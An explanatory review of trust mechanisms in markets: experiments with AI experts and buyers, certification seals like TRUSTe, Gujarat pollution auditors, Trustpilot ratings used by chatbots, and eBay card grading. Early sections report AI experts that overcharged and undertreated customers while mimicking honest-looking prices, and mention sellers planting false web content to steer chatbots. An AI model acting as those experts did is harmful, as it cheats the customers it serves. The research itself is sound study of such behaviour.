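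Human customers were also more suspicious of AI experts than of human ones. Without rules, 44 to 50 percent bought from an AI expert, compared with 66 percent from a human. Their suspicion was justified, because the AI experts were instructed to maximize their owner's income and always gave the cheap treatment while charging the higher price. Under liability, human customers bought from AI and human experts equally often.

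The table shows each market's total income as a share of the maximum. A market with no trade scores 27 percent because the four customers keep 6.4 of a possible 24. These figures are therefore not comparable with the 2011 ones.

| Experts | Customers | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| AI | Human | 37–38% | 39–43% | 83–84% |
| AI | AI | 27% | 27% | 100% |

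The AI experts earned more for their owners than human experts earned, mostly at the customers' expense. An owner would therefore have a reason to use them even though the market as a whole did worse.

One version of the AI expert received data from 300 human decisions. Under verifiability, it copied human experts' habit of setting prices that made both treatments equally profitable, and customers trusted it as much as they trusted humans. But it then gave every customer the cheap treatment. It had copied the prices that signal honesty but not the honest behavior, much as the Gemini sellers in the tool market copied the descriptions of better tools.

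### Telling customers what the AI is trying to do

Erlei then let human experts decide whether to let the AI set their prices and choose their treatments, and a large majority did. In one version, the AI always maximized the expert's income. In another, the expert could choose the AI's objective: the expert's own income, fairness between expert and customer, their total income, or no stated objective. A small majority chose an objective that took the customer's income into account. They did not know that customers might see their choice, so they weren't trying to attract business.

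When experts could choose their AI's objective and there were no other rules, showing the objective to customers raised the market's income from 52 to 74 percent of the maximum and the share of customers who bought from 66 to 80 percent. While objectives were hidden, 53 percent of customers chose an expert with a selfish AI, probably because it charged the lowest prices. Once customers could see the objectives, only 11 percent did, and the share choosing an expert whose AI maximized total income rose from 20 to 58 percent.

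When every AI was selfish, disclosing the AI's objective did not raise the market's income. It reduced the share of customers who bought from 70 to 56 percent. As a result, customers' average earnings rose from 1.2 to 2.1, while experts' fell from 1.9 to 1.1. Without rules, experts earned the most from a selfish AI whose objective was hidden, so they had a reason to keep it secret.

These results seem to conflict with the steering experiments, where a "Sponsored" label barely protected book buyers and investors followed a bank's chatbot even after learning of the bank's financial interest. But Erlei's customers, unlike the people who learned of the bias in those experiments, could turn to a rival adviser with a different goal. They also heard no sales pitch, because the AI experts did not talk to them.

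The disclosure also worked because the researcher guaranteed that it was true. In a real market, a seller with a selfish AI would claim that it puts customers first, and customers couldn't verify the claim. Erlei therefore suggests that regulators consider requiring companies to disclose their AI's objective. Inspecting an AI's instructions is easier than finding out a doctor's motives, but the instructions don't guarantee that the AI will treat customers well. In the all-AI markets, an AI told to care only about fairness still planned to undertreat about half of its customers with big problems under verifiability, and one told to maximize total income overcharged 92 percent of the time under liability. The second AI was still following its instructions, because overcharging doesn't change total income.

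Disclosing an assistant's objective would help mainly against steering by the company that runs it, but would not reveal manipulation by outside sellers. A chatbot instructed to put the user first could still have recommended the Apollo-9 tracker, because the false information came from the web pages it read.

### AI buyers with a memory

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the all-AI markets with a newer model, GPT-5.1, and added a 16-round version. Unlike a single round, this gave customers a chance to learn. In the single-round market without rules, AI customers again stayed away, except from experts told to maximize total income, who charged so little that they lost money.

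The customers came back over 16 rounds. Experts cut their prices, and where the experts were selfish, almost every customer was buying by round 4. The experts still planned to undertreat nearly everyone with a big problem. The AI customers could see past prices and results, but they chose mainly by price and did little to punish cheating.

Selfish experts in these markets collected about 4 per sale, the average cost of honest treatment. An honest expert would have earned nothing at that pooled price and could not have survived, even though sales figures would have looked healthy. Trade also became concentrated. An expert with any customers typically had about three of the four, compared with one or two in the human markets of 2011.

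Some AI customers could recognize experts from earlier rounds, as in the 2011 experiment, so experts could build a reputation. With selfish experts, reputation seemed to hurt customers, cutting their average income from 2.5 to 0.9 per round. With experts that had no stated objective, it seemed to help, raising customers' income from 1.6 to 2.9. But the higher figures, 2.5 and 2.9, are hard to explain. In the market with selfish experts and no reputation, customers paid 3.95 on average and the experts undertreated every big problem. If half of the problems were big, customers would earn about 1 per round on average by buying and 1.6 by staying away, so they could not average 2.5 by any mix of the two. Those customers may by chance have had more small problems, which the cheap treatment solves. The effect of reputation on customers' income is therefore uncertain, but cheating was widespread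 with and without it.

The AI experts' instructions mattered far more than reputation. The table covers markets with competition and reputation but no verifiability or liability. In each AI market, all four experts had the same objective.

| Experts | Undertreatment | Expert's income per round |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (2011) | 64% | 2.65 |
| AI, no stated objective | 87% | 2.17 |
| AI, own income | 100% | 1.57 |
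| AI, fairness | 5% | 0.93 |
| AI, total income | 3% | −1.06 |

The AI experts were almost entirely honest or almost entirely dishonest, while human sellers as a group fell in between. Instructing an AI expert to be honest also cost its owner money, except under verifiability, where experts told to be fair earned the most, 1.15 per round compared with about 0.9 for those told to be selfish or given no objective. Erlei and Meub therefore see some promise in verifiability, although it lowered total income in several of their AI markets and helped the 2011 human markets only when customers could choose their seller.

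### Choosing among AI systems of hidden quality

Customers also need to choose which AI to rely on. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 330 participants judged ten skin images, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews. For each case they could answer themselves or pick one of ten AI systems. A good system was right 90 percent of the time and a bad one 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common.

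The researchers assumed, based on earlier studies, that people would get about 55 percent of the cases right by themselves. A randomly chosen system would be right 67.5 percent of the time if three were bad, 45 percent if six were, and 22.5 percent if nine were. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. All of the good systems had high scores, but so did one in three of the bad ones, as if they had done well on a test that did not reflect real use. Someone who picked only from the high scorers would be right, on average, 81 percent of the time with three bad systems, 65 percent with six, and 34 percent with nine.

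When six of the ten systems were bad, the scores made using AI better than deciding alone, whereas choosing a system at random would have made it worse. Participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The scores helped people choose a better system, but did not change how often they used AI or help them recognize when to avoid it.

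Another group chose among nine bad systems and one good one, with enough information to identify the good one with certainty. Almost all of them picked it when they used AI, and they got about three more answers in ten right than people with no information. But they used it for only 58 percent of the cases, so they earned about 20 percent less than if they had always used it. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

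Disclosure in this experiment was always truthful, and the AI systems' makers could not change their prices or leave the market. The experiment therefore shows how buyers use honest information, but not whether such information would keep good systems on the market. Sellers in a real market would also try to raise the scores of bad systems, which would make the scores less useful as they became popular.

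### Who could be liable for a manipulated recommendation

Liability worked in every pairing of humans and AI, but the experiments made it easy to apply. One expert diagnosed the problem, chose the treatment and took the payment, and could not escape liability under the rules of the game. Several parties share these roles when a recommendation is manipulated. A seller makes the profit, a GEO vendor may write the false articles, a website publishes them, and the company that runs the assistant passes the claims on to the user.

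The seller is the obvious candidate, because it profits from the lie. But a duty to refund customers may not be enough. In the first worked example, a bad seller charges 84 and earns a profit of 74 per sale. If refunds were the only penalty, cheating would still be profitable unless about 88 percent of deceived buyers claimed one, and few buyers of a credence good know they have a claim. If one in ten claimed, each payment would have to be at least 740 to cancel the seller's profit.

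GEO vendors and publishers are easier to find than their many clients, and stopping one vendor would stop all of its campaigns. But so far, Chinese regulators have imposed only small fines on such companies, and the FTC has declined to blame an AI company for fake reviews written with its software.

The company that runs the assistant can be found and can pay damages. It also decides which pages the assistant relies on, so it may be able to prevent the harm most cheaply. But it may have earned nothing from the sale, and if it had to pay for every bad outcome, it would have a reason to be too cautious, like a doctor who fears lawsuits. Its assistant might send everyone with a headache to hospital, or recommend only famous brands, which would shut out honest but little-known sellers.

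Liability would also be hard to prove. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability requires a court to establish whether the treatment worked, which is hard for problems such as pain. The result may also depend on what the customer did afterwards. A chatbot user would have to show, too, what the chatbot recommended and that a seller's manipulation caused the mistake.

A narrower rule could make the company liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, such as checking the evidence behind a claim before repeating it. This would require less proof about the user's health or finances, but courts or regulators would have to decide which precautions are reasonable, and sellers would keep looking for ways around them. The experiments tested only liability that experts could not escape, so they don't show how well such a rule would work. Sellers can also accept liability voluntarily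 by staking a deposit on a claim, so that the buyer does not have to find them and sue.

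## A trust seal that attracted the wrong websites

Liability makes a seller pay for a bad product after the sale, while certification aims to protect buyers beforehand by having a third party inspect the product or the seller and vouch for it. One of the best-known certificates of the early web was TRUSTe's privacy seal, for which websites paid up to $7,999 a year. eBay showed the seal on its registration page, and Microsoft showed it beside the title of its privacy policy. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

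*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that websites with the seal were, on average, less trustworthy than websites without it.

### Comparing sites with and without the seal

Edelman took a list of more than 500,000 popular websites from a large American internet provider. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, entered a different email address into each form it found, and counted the messages that followed. The software also took programs that the sites offered, installed them on isolated virtual computers, and scanned them for spyware.

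The table compares sites with and without each of two seals. BBBOnLine was a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles complaints about companies.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

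A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In these data, about one in 591 trustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, compared with one in 264 untrustworthy sites. A visitor who chose sites by the seal would have done worse than one who ignored it. This is worse than the outcome the Gemini sellers produced, where descriptions carried no information.

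Edelman found that the gap remained when he allowed for traffic, since popular sites might be both safer and more likely to buy a seal, and when he separated .com and .org addresses from the rest. Interactive sites were a more serious concern, because their owners have more reason to buy a privacy seal and the sites can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a page of plain text. When he compared only sites with forms or downloads, the gap shrank by about a third but was still unlikely to be due to chance.

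The result rests on only 50 bad sites, all from the popular list. Among all 1,554 sites that TRUSTe listed as members in January 2006, 3.4 percent were untrustworthy, which is above the 2.5 percent for uncertified sites but well below twice that rate. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

BBBOnLine did better. Edelman found three untrustworthy sites among its 287, compared with about seven at the average rate. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. He writes that BBBOnLine's sites also did better when he looked only at interactive sites, but the figure in his table has a minus sign, which would mean the opposite and may be a misprint.

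### Why doubtful sites wanted it

TRUSTe mostly asked websites to describe their own practices and then waited for complaints. Some of its rules repeated American law, such as the requirement to let people unsubscribe from emails. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 on and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

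A signal works only if copying it costs a bad seller more than the seller gains. A lax seal costs every site about the same, and the sites that gain the most from it are the ones visitors would otherwise doubt.

Suppose that of 1,000 websites, 500 are honest and famous, 475 are honest and unknown, and 25 send spam or install spyware. The seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous site gains only $3,000 from it, since people trust the site anyway. An unknown honest site gains $12,000, and a bad one gains $30,000 because it makes more from each person it wins over. So the famous sites don't buy the seal, and all the others do. Of the 500 sites that show it, 25 are bad, which is 5 percent, twice the share among all websites. None of the sites without the seal are bad.

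Now suppose the certifier tests sites and makes them stop sending spam before it approves them. A bad site that earns $50,000 a year from spam would have to give that up as well as pay the fee, so it stays away and only honest sites have the seal. The fee is the same in both cases, so the seal's meaning depends on what else a bad site must give up to get it.

Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers got paid for each certificate they issued and nothing for rejecting an applicant. Stricter standards would therefore have left TRUSTe with fewer customers.

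TRUSTe had existed for years and showed no sign of disappearing. In theory, users should in time learn to ignore a seal that attracts untrustworthy websites, and websites would then stop paying for it. Edelman explains the seal's survival by saying that users learn slowly or never learn. Trustworthy companies had founded TRUSTe, partly because they preferred private certification to the regulation that the FTC was threatening. Their good reputation carried over to the seal, and doubtful sites could profit from it until users caught on.

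If that is right, the quality of the members should have fallen over time. Edelman recovered old membership lists from an internet archive. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4 percent in January 2006. But he had only recent ratings, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. He probably missed bad sites that had closed by then, which could make the early lists look more trustworthy than they were.

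When users do become suspicious of a seal, they also lose trust in honest sites that display it. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment that showed web seals to 757 people. Participants who found a seal unreliable or did not believe the organization behind it also mistrusted the website displaying it and suspected the site of trying to manipulate them. The experiment measured opinions rather than purchases.

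### TRUSTe's reply, and the FTC's case

TRUSTe responded to an early version of the study in September 2006. It called its process rigorous, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed on average and that every successful applicant had to change something first (TRUSTe, 2006). It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling a site untrustworthy, while TRUSTe would err toward calling one trustworthy.

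The objection about privacy has some merit. The seal covered what a website did with personal information, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's figures therefore don't show that TRUSTe misapplied its rules. He replies that users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. His examples include Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered free gifts and passed on its users' addresses. A test address he cites received 485 emails in a week. Another certified site, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that reinstalled itself after users removed it.

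By the time TRUSTe replied, it had dropped both companies. It said that a third site among Edelman's examples, FunWebProducts, had never held the seal and was in the member list because of a database error. Such an error could affect Edelman's statistics, because he had counted members from this list. Edelman answered that the list also contained six nearly identical sites from the same owner, some for 17 months or more. Even if all seven were among his 50 untrustworthy sites and none had held the seal, removing them would leave 4.7 percent of certified sites untrustworthy, still nearly twice the rate among uncertified sites.

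The FTC took action eight years later over a different failing. It alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised to carry out on members. TRUSTe had also let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a business in 2008. Under a settlement that the FTC announced in November 2014, the company paid $200,000 and had to stop misrepresenting how it certified websites. The payment was less than $200 for each missed review, a small fraction of the highest yearly fee.

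### Auditors who could not be hired or fired

Websites paid both TRUSTe and BBBOnLine to evaluate them, and BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year. BBBOnLine was still stricter, because applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and the local offices knew the companies they assessed. But BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the program to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau did fewer checks on the roughly 50,000 members of its other seal program, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

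Comparing the two seals can't show whether payment by the certified party was to blame, because the organizations differed in many other ways. An experiment in Gujarat, India, comes closer. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the regulator had required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

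Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although an auditor could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose the license for a false report. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time). The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

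The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated one in five of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
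- In the second year, the pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system, but near the end the engineers also checked a sample of them without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with a fifth of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

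The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many soot readings just under the limit.

Six months after the last audits, these factories' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of it came from cleaner water at the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few factories with extreme readings strongly affected the average, and when Duflo and colleagues capped those readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard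 deviations. Truthful reports mattered because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

The researchers made all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began. The researchers argue that the changes work only in combination. A well-paid auditor whose work nobody checked could still take money from the factory. An auditor whose work was checked but who depended on factories for business would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

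In 2015 the regulator required random assignment of auditors across Gujarat, and software now picks them. According to J-PAL, the factories again pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. In the trial, the money came from a research fund. If the new system works as well as the trial did, it is tolerable for the inspected company to pay, as long as it can't choose the inspector and the fee doesn't depend on the result.

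Credit ratings are the best-known case of the opposite arrangement, in which bond sellers hired the agencies that rated their bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency's ratings of packaged debts before the 2008 financial crisis. The research found that the agency's internal monitoring team judged more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the difference between them predicted later downgrades. Another study found that ratings from an agency paid by bond sellers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the first agency had more business at stake.

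### Labels for AI assistants

An assistant that can't judge a seller could look for a label, and assistants already do something close to this with Trustpilot, where customers rate companies. *Study of 800K AI Responses*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, examined answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode in March 2026. Review and trust sites made up 1.5 percent of the sources cited in answers to general questions about a product category, and 24 percent when the user asked whether to choose a particular brand. When ChatGPT cited Trustpilot, it mentioned the rated company's score or stars in 59 percent of answers. It sometimes treated a lack of Trustpilot reviews as a reason for doubt.

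The agency's headline result needs more caution. The median citation rate was 1 percent for brands without an active Trustpilot profile and 53.5 percent for brands with 1 to 13 reviews. But the rate seems to count answers that cite Trustpilot, and a chatbot can hardly cite a profile that doesn't exist. Trustpilot also commissioned the study, and Home of Direct Commerce's *Trustpilot launches new features to help brands boost visibility* describes the tools Trustpilot sells to make rated businesses more visible to AI.

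If assistants do penalize companies that have no Trustpilot profile, Trustpilot is in much the same position TRUSTe was. A profile is most valuable to sellers people would otherwise doubt, and thirteen fake reviews would cost only about $150 at the median Amazon price of $11.70 each. They may cost less where the reviewer doesn't have to buy anything.

The Italian Competition Authority's *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026) reports that Trustpilot failed to adequately verify that reviews were authentic, including some labelled "verified". Companies could also choose which customers to invite to write a review. A shop that invites only its satisfied customers gets an excellent score without any fake reviews, so even a perfect detector of fakes would not help. The authority also found that Trustpilot told users too little about the services it sells to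 the companies being reviewed.

A rater that sells services to the businesses it rates could also make them look worse to pressure them into buying. According to The Star's *Italy fines review platform Trustpilot $4.6 million for misleading consumers; shares slip* (2026), an investment firm that had bet against Trustpilot's shares accused it of creating fake profiles with negative reviews and then pressing companies to subscribe. Trustpilot denied this, and the Italian authority's announcement of the fine contains no such finding.

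Payment companies are building a different kind of label. In June 2026, Visa (2026) announced tools for purchases by AI agents, including a directory of merchants and agents it has verified as legitimate. Visa earns most of its money from payments, so its income depends less on approving applicants than a seal seller's does, although each additional merchant can bring it more payments. A public technical proposal, *AGTP-MERCHANT* (2026), would have an agent look up the merchant in a registry with several levels of trust immediately before buying.

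Both schemes would help against impostors, such as the copies of Russell & Bromley's shop that turned up in ChatGPT's answers. But they apply at the purchase, after the assistant has made its recommendation. Chris Jones, a payments consultant, says almost nobody verifies merchants at the moment an AI system recommends them (Vorniceanu, 2026). Identity checks also reveal little about quality, since a real company with a useless health device could pass one. If buyers or assistants took "legitimate" to mean "good", as users did with TRUSTe's privacy seal, the label would help such companies most.

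Content labels raise the same problem. A chatbot that ranks licensed news sites above personal accounts, as DeepSeek does, in effect makes those sites certifiers. When a GEO vendor offers one of them an article, the site earns a fee only if it accepts the article.

The Gujarat design could be adapted to this. A seller who wanted a label would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and the company that runs the assistant, or a regulator, would assign an inspector at random and have a second inspector repeat some of the tests. The first inspector would gain nothing by being lenient. When sellers choose their own certifier, the penalty has to be larger. If a certifier earns $5,000 by approving a bad seller, and a second inspector catches one in five such approvals, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed $25,000 to make honesty more profitable. In Gujarat, where the factory could not promise the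 auditor more work, a difference of 17,500 rupees ($350) between the best and worst pay accompanied a marked improvement, although the auditors may also have feared losing their licenses.

Certifiers often face few consequences for a false label. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability in its own. Edelman suggested that certifiers should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that regulators should make them publish the complaints they receive about the companies they certify.

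Buyers could also pay for the inspection themselves. In *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce*, Consumer Reports describes its early research on ways to supply verified information to shopping agents. Consumer Reports is an American non-profit that tests products and is funded largely by its members. Such a tester has no reason to please manufacturers, but it can test only as many products as its members' money will cover, and a small new seller may wait a long time to be tested.

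Web users in 2006 could not see how a seal's other holders behaved, but a company that runs a shopping assistant could. It could repeat Edelman's comparison every month by checking whether buyers return goods or complain more often when the seller holds a given label. If a label's holders did worse than other sellers, the label would count against them. The comparison would work for undelivered shoes and broken headphones, but not for credence goods such as supplements.

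## Trading cards on eBay: when reputation is enough and when inspection is needed

TRUSTe's seal attracted doubtful websites because a site could buy it without changing how it treated its users. Trading cards also have a certificate, but a card in poor condition can't easily get a high grade. A card's value depends on its condition, which buyers cannot judge from a listing. Some eBay sellers pay a grading company such as Professional Sports Authenticator (PSA) to inspect the card and grade it from 1 to 10, while others write "near mint" in the title, which is free but unverified.

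### Who pays for a grade

Kido and Ohtsubo (2026) collected 960,029 fixed-price listings of Pokémon cards from 60,386 eBay sellers between June and December 2025 for *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*. Sellers had paid for a PSA grade in 4 percent of the listings, graded the card themselves in 33 percent, and made no claim in 63 percent. The researchers looked up each card's usual price on a price-tracking site and gave each seller a reputation score that combined the percentage of positive ratings with the number of positive ratings minus negative ones.

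Self-grading was most common for cheap cards and reputable sellers, and paid grading for valuable cards and sellers with a weak or short record. For a seller of average reputation, paid grades became more common than usual once a card would fetch about $5 without one. For a seller one point higher on the reputation scale, that price was 27 percent higher. (One point is a little less than a standard deviation.)

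Reputation also affected prices. Among cards that sold, each extra point of reputation raised the price of a self-graded card by about 8 percent relative to its usual price, but lowered the price of a certified card by about 7 percent. Kido and Ohtsubo think that reputable sellers of certified cards choose to charge less and sell more, since these sellers found buyers more often and had about the same expected profit.

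These results cover one collectibles market over half a year, and reputations and grades were not randomly assigned. Reputable sellers may also take better photographs or choose better cards, which would raise prices too. Only 13.7 percent of the listings led to a sale, so the prices for the other cards are estimates from a statistical model.

### How reputation backs a claim

Kido and Ohtsubo explain the pattern with a model in which a seller who lies risks their reputation. A good card is worth V, a bad card is worth nothing, and only the seller knows which is which. A share π₀ of all cards is good. If the seller makes no claim, the card sells for its average value, π₀V.

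If buyers believe every claim, the owner of a bad card can get the full V by lying. But the buyer then discovers the lie and leaves bad feedback, which reduces the seller's future income. That loss is φρ, where ρ is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and φ is the penalty for a seller with a perfect reputation. The owner of a bad card stays honest as long as lying pays less than silence:

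V − φρ < π₀V, or V < φρ / (1 − π₀).

In Kido and Ohtsubo's illustration, φ is 0.5, π₀ is 0.3 and paid grading costs 0.2. If one unit is $100, grading costs $20 and a seller with a perfect reputation loses $50 by lying. A seller with a reputation of 0.8 loses $40 by lying and gains 70 percent of the card's value, V, so this seller describes cards worth up to $57 honestly.

Buyers discount claims about more valuable cards, because sellers would profit from lying if every claim were believed. If a card would be worth $70 in good condition, buyers pay $61 when this seller claims it is good. After the $40 cost of lying, the owner of a bad card makes $21, the same as selling it without a claim. About 6 percent of bad cards carry a false claim, and 87 percent of all claims are true. The owner of a good card could get the full $70 by paying $20 for a grade, but that would raise the price by only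 $9.

The more valuable the card, the more buyers discount the claim. When the discount reaches the grading fee, good sellers switch to certification. This happens when

V > (φρ + c) / (1 − π₀),

where c is the fee. For the seller in the example, that is $86.

| Seller's reputation | Claims are honest up to | Some sellers lie | Good sellers pay for a grade above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $14 | $14–43 | $43 |
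| 0.5 | $36 | $36–64 | $64 |
| 0.8 | $57 | $57–86 | $86 |
| 1.0 | $71 | $71–100 | $100 |

A better reputation raises both limits, which matches the division between self-graded and certified cards. It also raises the price of a self-graded card in the middle range, where buyers pay π₀V + φρ. In the model, a certified card sells for V whoever the seller is, because a bad card cannot get the certificate. The model therefore does not explain why reputable sellers charged less for certified cards.

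Kido and Ohtsubo chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from the listings. They also never saw the cards, so their study shows how much buyers trusted the claims but not whether the claims were true.

### Checking sellers' claims

In *Price, Quality and Reputation* (2005), Jin and Kato followed eBay auctions of five well-known baseball cards for seven months in 2001. Auctions of ungraded cards ended at prices 33 percent higher when the seller claimed a grade of 9, and 51 percent higher when the seller claimed a 10, than when the seller claimed less than 9. To check the claims, Jin and Kato bought 107 ungraded cards, about half from the sellers with the highest claims and half from sellers with modest claims or none, and sent them to a professional grader.

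The genuine cards from the two groups were about equally good, with average grades of 7.30 and 7.37. But four cards never arrived and seven were counterfeit, and nine of these 11 came from the sellers who made the highest claims.

Prices gave buyers good reason to doubt sellers who claimed a 10 without a certificate. In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card with a certified 10 sold for about $1,450, while copies with an uncertified claim of a 10 sold for $94 on average. Grading cost at most $20, so anyone who knew they owned a 10 would have paid for the certificate. Buyers in Kido and Ohtsubo's model would draw that conclusion and give such claims little credit. Some of the buyers Jin and Kato studied evidently did not, and the buyers of cards with a claimed 10 tended to be less experienced.

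Sellers behaved more as the model predicts. Those who claimed a grade of 9 or 10 had an average net score of about 300 ratings, compared with 700 to 2,000 for the others. Reputable sellers were also less likely to send a fake or nothing, but among genuine cards, a seller's rating did not predict the grade. Buyers in 2001 did not pay more for a claim when a reputable seller made it, whereas the buyers Kido and Ohtsubo studied did in 2025.

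One possible reason for the change is that eBay made reputations easier to see. Until March 2003, a buyer had to open another page to find a seller's negative ratings. Then eBay began showing the percentage of positive ratings on the listing itself. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that prices responded to the share of negative ratings only after eBay did this.

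### Sellers who cheat before they leave

Cabral and Hortaçsu also showed that a bad rating hurts a seller's sales. They reconstructed the histories of 819 eBay sellers of coins, laptops and Beanie Babies, a brand of collectible soft toy. A typical seller's weekly sales were growing by about 7 percent before the first negative comment and shrinking by about 7 percent after it. Sales also fell after 41 comments that buyers had marked as negative by mistake, with text such as "Great to deal with", so the rating itself seems to reduce sales, and not only worse service.

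This penalty works only on sellers who plan to stay. By January 2004, 256 of the 819 had stopped selling or no longer had a valid account. Among those whose records survived, 4.4 percent of the comments on their last 25 sales were negative or neutral, compared with 1.6 percent over their whole careers. One seller with 22,755 positive comments received 11 bad ones in the last 25 sales, after 54 in all earlier sales. Some sellers may have left because complaints ruined their business, not cheated because they planned to leave. But the figures omit the deleted accounts, which may have included some of the worst cheats.

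In the model, φ falls to zero for a seller who is about to leave, and so does the highest value at which a claim stays honest. A seller can also build a reputation in order to exploit it. One seller in Jin and Kato's study completed seven sales properly, then waited more than three weeks, until eBay had deleted the details of those sales. The seller then committed fraud in 25 of the next 27 auctions, all within a week, and abandoned the account.

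Ratings also count the same whatever the item is worth. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), an established dealer sold matched lots of postcards under his own name and under new identities. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more when he used his own name. Suppose a seller of $10 cards would lose that premium, worth $0.81 per card, by lying, and that a lie gains 70 percent of a card's value, as in the example above. Lying about one $10 card gains $7, which the seller would lose over the next nine sales. Lying about a $1,000 card gains $700, which would take more than 860 sales of $10 cards to lose.

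### What eBay added

Buyers who had been cheated did not always say so. Until May 2008, sellers could give buyers negative ratings, and Cabral and Hortaçsu found that a buyer who left a negative comment had a 40 percent chance of getting one back. After eBay banned these ratings, the quality of service improved. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard*, attribute 49 to 77 percent of the improvement to poor sellers losing business, though these sellers stayed on eBay. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) attribute most of the improvement to sellers behaving better.

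eBay's feedback still missed many complaints. In October 2011, buyers left negative feedback on 0.39 percent of 44 million American transactions but opened a formal dispute over 1 percent, according to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014). Even if every negative comment came from a buyer who also opened a dispute, only about two in five disputed sales would have hurt the seller's public record. Kido and Ohtsubo's limit shrinks in proportion to the chance that a lie damages the seller's reputation, so at a two-in-five chance, the seller with a reputation of 0.8 could make believable claims only up to about $22 instead of $57. Buyers who never came back to eBay rarely left feedback, so the public record left out many of the people with the most reason to complain.

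A platform can also compensate buyers directly. In 2001, eBay refunded up to $200, minus $25, for items that never arrived, but did not guarantee quality. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) found that eBay's later, broader buyer protection reduced the extra price that sellers with a reputation badge could charge. Sellers' quality improved, more low-quality sellers left, and total welfare rose by an estimated 2.9 percent.

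Protecting buyers can backfire, however. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied Eachnet, an early Chinese site similar to eBay. In their model, protected buyers trust sellers more, which makes the market more attractive to cheats and can leave buyers with less reason to trust them. The Eachnet data fit this prediction, since stronger protection went with less favorable ratings. The result probably depends on who pays for the refunds, because a refund deters cheating only if the seller pays for it.

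### A harder badge to get

Until September 2009, eBay awarded a "Powerseller" badge mainly for sales volume and positive feedback. Buyers took it as eBay's endorsement, but it gave sellers little reason to provide good service. eBay then replaced it with a "Top Rated Seller" badge. To qualify, a seller also needed very few one- or two-star ratings and very few disputes, which only eBay could see. Sellers with the badge paid lower fees and appeared higher in search results.

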